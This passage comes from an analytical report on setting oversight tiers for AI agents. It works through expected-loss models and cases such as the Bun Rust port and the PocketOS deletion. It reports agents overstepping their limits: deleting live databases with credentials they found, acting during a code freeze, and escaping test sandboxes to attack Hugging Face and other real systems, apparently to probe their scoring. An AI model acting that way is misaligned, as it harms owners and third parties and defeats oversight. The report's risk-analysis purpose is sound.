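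Bahidika calls this problem tier laundering and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends it out in 25 small web requests. The proposed remedy keeps a record of recent actions and recalculates the tier before each new one:

1. Look up the tier of the action by itself.
2. Compare the recent sequence, including this action, with a list of known harmful patterns, each of which has its own tier.
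3. Check running totals for the session, such as costs, changes made and sensitive files read. If any total is over its limit, the tier is at least approve.
4. Apply the strictest of the resulting tiers.

For the two deletions, the owner could add the pattern "a resource and its last copy" and assign it to the forbid tier. A limit of 50 deletions a day would not prevent this harm, which takes only two. The totals are for sequences that nobody has described in advance, and by themselves they can raise an action only to the approve tier. An agent could also stay below the limits by working slowly or spreading the work over several sessions.

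Bahidika has not tested the method. It is also hard to apply when several agents share the work. Hsu and colleagues describe a group in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a payment and a third submits it. Together they can move money, although none could alone. Hsu and colleagues would classify and test the group as a whole. For the deletion agent, a simpler safeguard is a single program that controls both databases and backups and blocks deletion of the last copy of anything.

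### Who sets the thresholds

These rules depend on words such as "high" and "serious", which the frameworks mostly leave owners to define. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that banks choose the degree of human control by amount, reversibility and risk, but leaves the amounts to future work. An owner who gains from automation has a reason to choose lenient thresholds. If "high consequence" starts at $250,000, the loss of a $200,000 database is low consequence. Ghanem's rule could then permit the agent to delete it at L3, even without a backup, if there is a reliable check and little exposure to attackers.

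*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that software could also learn the thresholds from what users approve. This is reasonable for web searches, but elsewhere it could turn careless approvals into permanent permission. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its prompts. If users approved each prompt independently at that rate, software that stopped asking about a type of action after 20 approvals in a row would have a 54% chance of stopping after the first 20 prompts.

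One reply is that a single threshold for everyone would also be wrong, because a loss that bankrupts one company is trivial to another. Ghanem accepts that letting each owner set thresholds makes organisations harder to compare. He requires the person who sets them to be independent of the team that builds or runs the agent, and Bahidika requires the choice to be documented and auditable. Hsu and colleagues treat an agent as "unprofiled" if its limits are unspecified, and the bank must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk. They also acknowledge the incentive to classify agents favourably, and say that pilots would have to test whether their countermeasures are enough.

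These safeguards work better for the owner's losses than for other people's. A company can decide how much of its own money to risk, but its customers have not agreed to its definition of "low consequence". For harm to customers, a contract, a regulator or the customers themselves should set the threshold.

### When strict tiers weaken approval

If an owner responds by requiring more approvals, approvers may review each request less carefully. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents whose users act as approvers. They also ask how to stop an agent with harmful aims from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

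If approval logs show that people reflexively accept an agent's proposals, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent from the level at which a person approves every important action to the next level of autonomy. At that level, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. They look for signs such as very short review times and few edits or rejections. A low rejection rate can also mean that the agent is good, so they suggest testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals as well.

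*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns against uniform oversight for the same reason. It uses three tiers (autonomous, notify and approve) and recommends automatically filtering out clear policy violations so that people see only ambiguous cases. If a reviewer does not respond in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default, which for the deletion agent is to keep the database. But the guidance has no forbid tier, so an action that no review could make acceptable would still go to a reviewer.

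### From expected loss to tiers

The expected-loss rule can show which tier fits an action. Automatic operation costs p × L per action, and approval costs r + p × (1 − c) × L. A notice costs n to read. If it leads someone to reverse a share d of wrong actions in time, at a cost of k each, the notify tier costs

n + p × (d × k + (1 − d) × L)

The best tier is the one with the lowest cost. If even that cost exceeds the benefit b, the agent should not take the action.

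Suppose the agent errs on 0.5% of deletions, a review costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, and a notice costs $0.50. The owner of an unused disk keeps a copy of it for a week. A wrong deletion costs $2,000 if nobody notices within that week, but an engineer who reads the notice restores the disk in time in 90% of cases, at a cost of $20. In the other three rows, a notice does not prevent any loss.

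| Deletion | L | Automatic | Notify | Approve | Best tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | $200 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.20 | Automatic |
| Disk with a copy kept for a week | $2,000 | $10.00 | $1.59 | $3.00 | Notify |
| Customer database, 99% reliable backup | $2,300 | $11.50 | $12.00 | $3.30 | Approve |
| Customer database, no backup | $200,000 | $1,000 | $1,000.50 | $201 | Forbid |

The disk and the backed-up database have similar average losses but belong in different tiers, because a prompt notice can save the disk but doesn't help with the database. A stricter tier is not always safer. For the disk, approval leaves an expected loss of $2.00 from errors, while a notice leaves $1.09. The lower figure depends on engineers reading the notices, which an owner would have to check, as they would a reviewer's catch rate.

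The result for the backed-up database depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, approval would cost $10.94 and the action would belong in the forbid tier. For a company that a $200,000 loss would bankrupt, the action belongs in that tier anyway, because the second condition, the limit on the probability of an unacceptable loss, overrides the average.

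### When a ban is better than a calculation

When an action's benefit is small and the possible loss is large and uncertain, the owner loses less by banning the action than by testing whether a ban is needed. A ban gives up at most the action's benefit. For example, if 0.8% of 200 daily deletions concern customer databases, banning them gives up 1.6 deletions a day, worth $8. Showing that the agent is reliable enough to make these deletions without a backup would take about 120,000 trials without a failure.

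A ban is also better when an action could change the figures in the calculation. An agent that can disable backups, widen its own permissions or switch off its reviewer can change L, c or both after the owner has estimated them. Bahidika puts changes to an agent's own oversight in the forbid tier, and Ghanem lets only people change envelopes and controls. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, has a milder rule. Its agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, where a change could alter their own permissions. But in "autopilot" mode the agent acts without confirmation, so a ban that has to hold in every mode must be enforced outside the agent.

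When an attacker chooses the inputs, p no longer measures how often failures will happen. If someone has learned how to trigger a flaw that normally affects one request in a million, it will occur every time. A larger expected gain also doesn't justify violating a person's rights.

Bans are a poor choice when inaction is dangerous. A security agent that may never disconnect a computer will leave customer records exposed whenever no person is available. In that case, b includes the theft that the agent would prevent, which may do far more harm than disconnecting the wrong computer for ten minutes. A narrow envelope with an automatic expiry suits this action better than a ban.

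### When to reclassify an action

A tier is valid only while the facts behind it hold. Changing the model mainly affects the failure probability, but it can also lower the catch rate if the new agent makes mistakes that its reviewer tends to miss. New permissions affect severity and reversibility. For example, if someone gives the deletion agent access to the backup store, every database deletion becomes riskier, even though the agent's delete command has not changed. A new setting can change all of these factors at once.

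Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate lapses if the agent's model, instructions, tools or environment change, though renewal could be faster after a minor update. In Hsu and colleagues' account, if a bank builds its agents on a shared platform and the platform exceeds its stated limits, the reliability claims of every agent that depends on it become void. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, recommends in *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* reassessing a system's autonomy and influence periodically, such as after major updates.

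Reassessing the whole system can miss a change to one action, so the owner should also record why each action is in its tier. For a backed-up customer database, the owner might record that the agent cannot reach the backup, that 99% of restores work and that the reviewer catches 80% of errors. If any of these stops being true, the action should move to a stricter tier immediately and return only after new tests. A better model justifies moving the deletion of a database without a backup out of the forbid tier only if the owner can show that p is now below one in 40,000.

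## Software operations: from drafting code to deleting databases

Software teams often give one agent both harmless and potentially ruinous work in the same session. An agent fixing a bug starts by reading code, but if its credentials allow, it can also delete the disk that holds the customers' records.

Developers keep a project's code in a shared store called a repository. An agent drafts a change on its own copy, then opens a pull request, a proposal that others can review. Merging adds the change to the main version, and deploying puts that version on the live systems. A migration changes the structure of a live database, for example by splitting full names into first names and surnames.

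### Where the class changes

The table applies the five factors to seven actions on a live product. All seven could be automatic in a test environment that an engineer can easily rebuild.

| Action | Severity | Reliability | Reversibility | Oversight | Scale | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | None, unless a file holds a key | Rarely matters | Nothing to undo | None needed | One session | Automatic |
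| Draft a change | Wasted work | Tests find many errors | Discard the draft | Comes later | One copy | Automatic |
| Open a pull request | Reviewers' time | Tests find many errors | Close it | Starts here | One team | Notify |
| Merge | Others build on the error | Tests find many errors | Revert, with care | Last check of the code | All developers | Approve |
| Deploy | Customers lose service | Live use exposes new errors | Return to the old version | Last check before customers | All users | Approve |
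| Migrate a database | Damaged records | Depends on the live data | Hard once new records arrive | Rehearsal on a copy | All records | Approve |
| Delete a storage volume | Lost records | Tests cannot tell who needs it | None without a backup | Only beforehand | Everything on the volume | Forbid |

The severity class first changes at the pull request, because of scale. An agent can open fifty pull requests a day, and each one takes up other people's time. The class changes again at the merge, because of oversight. A reviewer or a test can reject code before it is merged, but afterwards other developers rely on it. The class changes for the last time at deletion, because of reversibility. Deleted data may be impossible to recover.

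Deploying and migrating stay in the approve tier, but the approver needs more evidence than they would to approve a merge. Deployment makes failures more severe, though a staged rollout can limit this. Migration makes recovery harder, because restoring the old copy would erase any records added since.

This classification holds only if the agent's permissions limit it to the actions it was assigned. Reading code is harmless unless a file contains a key to the live systems, which an agent that was supposed to only read and draft can use to delete a storage volume.

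### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work. Sumner created Bun and has worked at Anthropic since it bought the project in December 2025. He used an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, so he had reasons to present the result favourably, but he also lists what went wrong.

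In Zig, programmers have to write code to release memory the program no longer needs. Bun's developers sometimes forgot to do this or did it twice, which caused memory leaks and crashes. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that porting it by hand would have taken three engineers a year, with no time for other improvements. So the realistic alternative was to stay with Zig and keep fixing the bugs one at a time. The AI port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

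Sumner first spent three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each change, two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers received the change without the writer's reasoning, but they ran on the same model as the writer and may have missed some of the same errors.

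None of the port's code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and once the program ran, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 still failed. An agent that failed this often would be unfit to delete anything valuable. Here, p was high but L was close to zero, because nobody was using the code yet and the compiler and tests caught many of the errors automatically.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and do not depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the team could run the same tests on both versions. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms. He reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests, and he checked that they were running. The change added more than a million lines, which would take about 25 working weeks to read at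 1,000 lines an hour. Sumner read a lot of the code, but his approval depended heavily on the tests and the automated reviews.

He also kept the merge separate from the release. The last Zig version, 1.3.14, remained the stable release, and users who wanted the port had to install a preview. The team could have abandoned the port without affecting users of the stable release, although each later change to the Rust code would have made the merge harder to revert.

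Claude Code users received the port before the public did, in a version released on 17 June. Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 inside his copy of Claude Code while Bun's newest public release was still 1.3.14. Sumner says that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed any other difference. Bun has since included the port in its public 1.4 release.

### What the tests missed

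Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and then broke. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, a single line both checked a result and updated a list of files. Rust leaves this kind of check out of release builds, so the update never ran in those builds and some web pages no longer refreshed properly during development. Debug builds still worked. In another case, an agent left a placeholder where the program needed a real size limit. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

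By the rule of three, 1.39 million clean checks would put the failure rate below about one in 460,000, but only if the checks were independent and a random sample of what users do. Developers write tests for cases they have thought of, and many tests repeat similar operations. The suite was strong evidence that Bun still did what the tests covered, but weaker evidence about everything else.

The port also removed faults. Sumner reports that version 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that the team can reproduce in the last Zig version. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, ran the same script on both versions. On the Zig version, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, and in a longer test it grew until the system stopped the program. On the Rust version, it peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Prisma also found that a set of database connections that used to freeze after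 a pause now recovered.

These results do not show how often AI-written code in general introduces defects. Prisma tested faults it already knew about, and Sumner's totals of 128 and 19 count bugs without weighing their severity. The 19 are only the regressions found so far. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists fixes for 36 security flaws in the week of the merge. Some of these flaws may be older than the port, because the agents copied the Zig code closely.

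Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating the result: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. The test suite matters most for classification because, without it, the same agents could have produced the same million lines, but many more errors would have reached users.

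### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, less than two weeks before the port began, another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS. The company makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. When he wrote it, nobody had recovered the data.

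According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging (test) environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The deletion required an API token, a key that lets one program give commands to another. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the backups were stored on the same volume and were deleted with it.

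On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the request itself but disagrees about some of the surrounding circumstances.

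| Point | Crane, before the recovery | Abdelwahab, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway did not make the choice obvious |
| Deletion | Immediate and without confirmation | Immediate through this older route, while the dashboard waits 48 hours |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Made to look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |
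| Data | Three months missing | All recovered |

Abdelwahab describes tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, whereas Crane says that none of these limits was available. But none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. If Crane needed to manage the live product's domains, even a token limited to that project might have let the agent delete the live volume.

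### What PocketOS got back

Some reports still describe a permanent loss. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, mentions significant data loss in its AI-generated summary. Both accounts match Crane's first post but not what he and Railway said later.

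According to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch. Live Science added Railway's confirmation to its article, *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data came back "apparently in full". Crane and Railway both say the database was recovered, but the claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway, so the word "apparently" is reasonable.

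The harm was therefore mostly an outage of more than 30 hours and the emergency work it caused. In the running example, where customers lose $8,000 an hour, a 30-hour outage would cost $240,000, more than the $200,000 assumed for permanent data loss.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent's reply listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presented this reply as an admission by the agent.

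The model's reply does not establish why it deleted the database. As Live Science explains, a language model generates such statements from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far. Asking it why it destroyed a database tends to prompt an apology, and the model can write a plausible apology even if that apology does not describe what led to the deletion.

A log of the agent's actions could show whether it opened Railway's documentation before sending the request, but not whether it "guessed", as its reply says. The token's permissions and the behaviour of Railway's servers are better evidence, and they explain why a mistaken request could succeed whatever the agent's reason for sending it.

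### Which single change would have helped

Crane and Abdelwahab discuss three changes that could each have made the incident milder.

| Change | Likely effect on 24 April | Tier of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to managing domains | Railway refuses the request | Still forbid, but now enforced |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | PocketOS cancels the deletion | From forbid to approve |
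| Tested backups outside the volume | PocketOS restores its data after an outage | From forbid to approve |

The delay would probably have been enough in this case. Crane says he contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had nearly two days left to cancel. Railway has since added the delay to requests from programs, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. The delay would help less with a database that somebody opens only once a quarter.

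Separate backups would have helped PocketOS only if it had known about them and been able to use them. Railway says it already kept copies at another site, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it had not told Crane whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway eventually restored.

The narrower token protects against the widest range of failures, because it also blocks harmful actions that no backup can undo, such as copying customer records to a public page. But the agent might still have found another key in another file.

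### Other reported deletions

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to the live systems. The description of the freeze comes from social media posts by the user, Lemkin. The agent's replies included a claim that it had panicked, but this is no better evidence of the cause than the statement Crane received.

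*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a forum post by johanstivenrengifo, describes a similar failure by Railway's own built-in agent. The user had asked it to analyse a connection error, and it reportedly replaced the database and deleted the disk that held its data. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, although the user later marked the case as solved. Abdelwahab says the agent submits all destructive operations to the user for review. If the report is accurate, the review either failed to prevent the deletion or was not in force at the time.

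AI's role in the most recent case is disputed. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of the television show *The Challenge Sverige*. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, Aftonbladet's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, first cited a technical fault. Its programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and TV4 finally announced that its investigation had attributed the loss to a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

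The phrase "human factor" leaves open whether somebody misused an AI tool, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that the programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement. The severity of the loss is easier to explain, because Mastiff's backup system failed. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

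Lists of such cases do not give a failure rate, because nobody counts the deletions that went well and companies can keep their failures quiet. Ten reported disasters would mean a p of one in 1,000 if agents had made 10,000 comparable deletions, but one in a million if they had made ten million. A dramatic case can also reach millions of people, as Crane's post did, and then appear in several lists with details that nobody has corrected. The lists are still useful for finding scenarios and estimating severity, which are two parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, but they do not supply the third part, probability.

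### Written instructions and enforced permissions

Crane had given the agent written safety rules in addition to Cursor's. He concludes that such rules are advisory, and that the hosting company has to enforce limits through its tokens and its handling of destructive requests. The freeze at Replit supports this conclusion, if Lemkin described it accurately.

Written rules can also fail to cover a harmful action. One rule in the agent's reply prohibits destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. The PocketOS deletion was a web request to Railway, so an agent could have obeyed that rule and still deleted the volume.

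The port of Bun shows when instructions are enough. About two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to run Git commands that interfered with each other's work, including one that discards unsaved changes. Sumner had the agents instructed not to use such commands and split them across four copies of the code, and the work went ahead. Giving every agent its own copy would have used too much disk space. A lapse would have wasted some computing time, so a simple, imperfect rule was good enough.

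Instructions were no longer enough when the agents ran Bun's heavier tests, some of which start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. Sumner then had the operating system limit their memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times, because the limits he describes did not cover the disk. Enforced limits can also have bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which Cursor's agent ran commands after a user had told it not to run anything, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a bug in the feature that should have prevented this.

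In the running example, an instruction lowers p, while a permission can cap L. Suppose the owner tells the deletion agent to check with an engineer before deleting a customer database, and this prevents 90% of the wrong deletions. The expected loss falls from $1,000 to $100 per deletion, which is still 20 times the benefit. Limiting the agent's credentials to the test environment would reduce the expected loss to $1.

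## Security operations: from sorting alerts to testing live systems

The deletion agent can nearly always wait for approval. If an engineer takes until Monday, the owner pays for a few more days of storage. A security agent often has less time, because an intruder keeps copying records while the request awaits approval. The intruder also controls some of the agent's inputs and will look for ones that make it fail.

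### When to isolate a machine without asking

Suppose security software raises an alert that a laptop is sending company files to a stranger. An agent can immediately isolate the laptop by cutting it off from the network, or leave it connected until an analyst reviews the alert. Let q be the chance that the alert is true, F the loss from isolating a healthy laptop, and D the loss that an intruder causes before the analyst reviews the alert.

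Isolating at once costs F if the alert is false, or (1 − q) × F on average. Waiting costs D if the alert is true, or q × D on average. Isolating is therefore cheaper when

q × D > (1 − q) × F

Moving the terms with q to one side gives

isolate at once when q > F / (F + D)

This is another form of the rule b > p × L. The benefit b is the avoided loss, q × D, the failure probability p is 1 − q, and the severity L is F.

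| Machine | Cost of a wrong isolation (F) | Loss from waiting (D) | Isolate at once if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $100 | $20,000 | 0.5% |
| Payment server | $50,000 | $20,000 | 71% |

In a hypothetical case, isolating a laptop by mistake costs $100 and isolating one correctly saves $20,000. Isolating laptops then saves money even if 199 of every 200 alerts are false, because the 199 mistakes cost $19,900 in total.

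The chance q depends on how common intrusions are, as well as on the accuracy that a vendor advertises. Suppose the software detects 99% of intrusions and raises a false alert on 1% of healthy machines. If one machine in 1,000 has an intruder, then 100,000 machines produce 99 true alerts and 999 false ones, so an alert has a 9% chance of being true. A q of 9% is high enough to justify isolating a laptop but far too low to justify isolating the payment server.

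The owner can change both thresholds. The $20,000 loss might come from $10,000 of damage an hour over a two-hour wait. If an analyst on duty answers within three minutes, the loss falls to $500 and the thresholds rise to 17% and 99%, so the agent should ask before isolating even a laptop on the 9% alert. If a spare payment server takes over immediately and a wrong isolation costs only $1,000, the server's threshold for a two-hour wait falls from 71% to 5%, and the agent can act on the same alert without asking.

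The thresholds do not protect against a shared fault. If a bad update makes the software flag all of a company's 10,000 laptops, an agent that follows the rule isolates every one, at a cost of $1 million, and causes an outage like the one CrowdStrike's file caused for its customers. An action envelope could allow 20 isolations an hour and require approval for more. In a real outbreak, this cap would delay isolating the 21st infected laptop, so someone who can raise the cap has to be reachable at any hour.

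### Which security actions an agent may take alone

For each security action, Ghanem sets a highest autonomy level: L2 (approval each time), L3 (an envelope) or L4 (full autonomy).

| Action | Highest level | What makes it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts | L4 | The ranking changes nothing on the network, and someone audits it for drift |
| Block a source of traffic, with automatic expiry | L3 | The envelope limits how long and how often, and a person checks a sample |
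| Isolate a live machine | L3, or L2 without tested automatic restoration | The envelope limits the possible harm |
| Deploy a patch that an AI wrote | L3, or L2 without conventional tests and automatic rollback | A few systems get the patch first, and an independent check confirms the fix |
| Attack an isolated replica | L3 | The agent can reach only the replica, outgoing traffic is blocked, and a person can halt it |
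| Attack or scan a live system | L2 | A person authorises each target for a limited time and can halt the agent |

Ghanem's rule and the isolation threshold can lead to different decisions. Suppose an alert on a payment server with no tested restoration is 90% likely to be true. Isolating the server at once costs $5,000 on average and waiting costs $18,000, so isolation is the right choice under the threshold. Ghanem's rule would require a person's approval, and if the decision could not wait for one, the agent would not be allowed to isolate the server. The rule therefore costs $13,000 more on average than immediate isolation. It is easier to justify when the probability is uncertain, because an owner rarely knows whether it is 90% or 60%, and at 60% isolation would cost more than waiting.

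An agent that ranks alerts can cause analysts to miss an intrusion, even though it only changes the order of a list. If 1,000 alerts arrive each day and the analysts have time for 100, the alert ranked 101st goes unread. Attackers also shape the data behind the alerts, which counts against an L4 rating because Ghanem's conditions for L4 include low exposure to attackers. Ranking deserves L4 if people eventually read every alert, or if a random sample from the bottom of the list shows that almost no real threats end up there. Otherwise its severity is the loss from a missed intrusion.

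### What measurements exist

An owner needs a value for q to use the threshold, but independent error rates for automated triage are hard to find. The measurements Ghanem cites are for a related task, in which a model judges whether code contains a security flaw. Ding and colleagues tested a model that had scored 68% on a popular benchmark, using a measure that combines missed flaws with false alarms. After they removed duplicated and mislabelled examples, it scored about 3%. Ullah and colleagues found that renaming parts of a program without changing what it does reversed GPT-4's verdict in about one in six cases, and adding unrelated functions reversed it in about one in four.

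GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are much better at security work, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current product would perform. The drop from 68% to 3% is still relevant because it came from the benchmark, and it could happen to any model tested on examples like those in its training data.

A company can measure q on its own alerts. For a few weeks, the agent records which machines it would have isolated, without isolating them, and analysts establish which of those alerts were true. If none of 600 alerts of one type were true, q for that type would be below 0.5% by the rule of three, and the agent should no longer isolate laptops in response to such alerts. The result holds only until the software, the network or the attackers change.

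### The AI Cyber Challenge

The evidence for finding and repairing flaws is better. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest in which seven finalist teams built systems that worked without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11.

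DARPA and Ghanem both describe 68% as the share of discovered flaws that the teams patched. But the teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 they found.

The average cost of about $152 is per successful task, not per flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts proving that a flaw exists, patching it and assessing a bug report as separate tasks, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found. A company running only one of the systems would spend less but would probably find fewer flaws. Even $5,000 is modest, since companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw, according to DARPA.

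The contest suits automation well. The systems searched copies of the software, so L was near zero: a mistake wasted computing time but harmed nobody. Checking was also easy for many flaws, because a conventional program can confirm the discovery by making the software crash. Deploying the patches on live systems is a different action with a higher severity, and the contest did not test it.

Delays in patching also do harm. Teams in the contest took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the contest, who said health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw and other sectors take 60 to 90. The contest and health care figures measure different things, because most of a hospital's delay comes after the patch is written, when the hospital has to test it and find a time to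 take equipment out of service.

Suppose an unpatched flaw carries a 0.1% chance per day of a $200,000 break-in. Waiting to patch it costs about $200 a day on average, or roughly $14,000 over 75 days and $78,000 over 491 days. If 2% of patches are faulty and a faulty one causes a $50,000 outage, installing a patch untested costs $1,000 on average. A day of testing is therefore worth the $200 if it catches more than a fifth of the faulty patches. Waiting two months for approval would cost more than it saves, even if the approver caught every faulty patch.

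### Why an attacker makes the failure rate useless

A measured failure rate is an average over the inputs in the test. If Q(x) is how often an input x occurs and f(x) is the chance that the agent fails on it, then

p = Σ Q(x) × f(x)

An attacker who wants the agent to fail looks for the input with the highest f(x) and sends only that one, instead of drawing inputs from Q. The failure rate during the attack is then that f(x) rather than p, even if the test was sound.

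Suppose a detector misses one malicious program in 1,000. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can test variants in private. If each variant has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past it, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one that works, by the rule of three. The attacker can then keep using that variant. Ghanem contrasts this with a poor recommendation from a shopping site, which a customer ignores and nobody tries to reproduce.

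Attackers can exploit false alarms as well as missed intrusions. If an outsider can produce traffic that looks like an intrusion on the payment server, the agent will isolate the server, and the owner will lose $50,000 even though nobody has broken in. Once somebody has learned to forge such alerts, a record showing that 90% of them were true no longer predicts whether the next one will be.

The same applies to the deletion agent. Suppose it treats any database labelled "temporary" as unused, and every employee's account can edit the labels. When nobody has tampered with the labels, 0.5% of its deletions are mistakes. An intruder with one stolen account can label 50 customer databases "temporary", and the agent will delete all 50. If the owner thinks there is a 2% chance each year that somebody will do this, the expected loss is 0.02 × 50 × $200,000 = $200,000 a year. The 0.5% does not appear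 in that calculation, so a more accurate model would not reduce the loss. The owner could reduce it by capping the number of deletions per day or by checking each database against billing records that the stolen account cannot edit.

Detection software that learns from recent activity may also come to treat theft as normal if an intruder steals a little more each week. Ghanem therefore leaves the decision to retrain a detection model to people, and asks for an independent party to evaluate the retrained model on data not used in training. If attackers may have influenced what an industrial control system treats as normal, he allows the machine only to advise.

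However, attackers' attempts take time and can leave traces, and a detector they cannot run privately is harder to study. Owners can learn something about these limits by hiring people to attack the agent. The effort needed for the first success is a more useful measure than the share of attempts that failed, because an attacker needs only one success. Ghanem adds that owners should keep their test cases secret and replace them regularly, since an attacker who knows the cases can prepare for them.

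### Security tests that reached real systems

An agent may attack an isolated replica, within set limits, because it cannot reach real systems from there. In the summer of 2026, three organisations that test AI models discovered that their agents had acted against real systems. In two cases, the agents were supposed to have no internet access. In the third, the testers had allowed internet access but expected the agents to attack only a simulated network.

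The largest case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

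The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical account as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence that the public models were tampered with. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and says it did so largely with its own AI.

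OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into the live systems of three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment.

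Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data from one organisation. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

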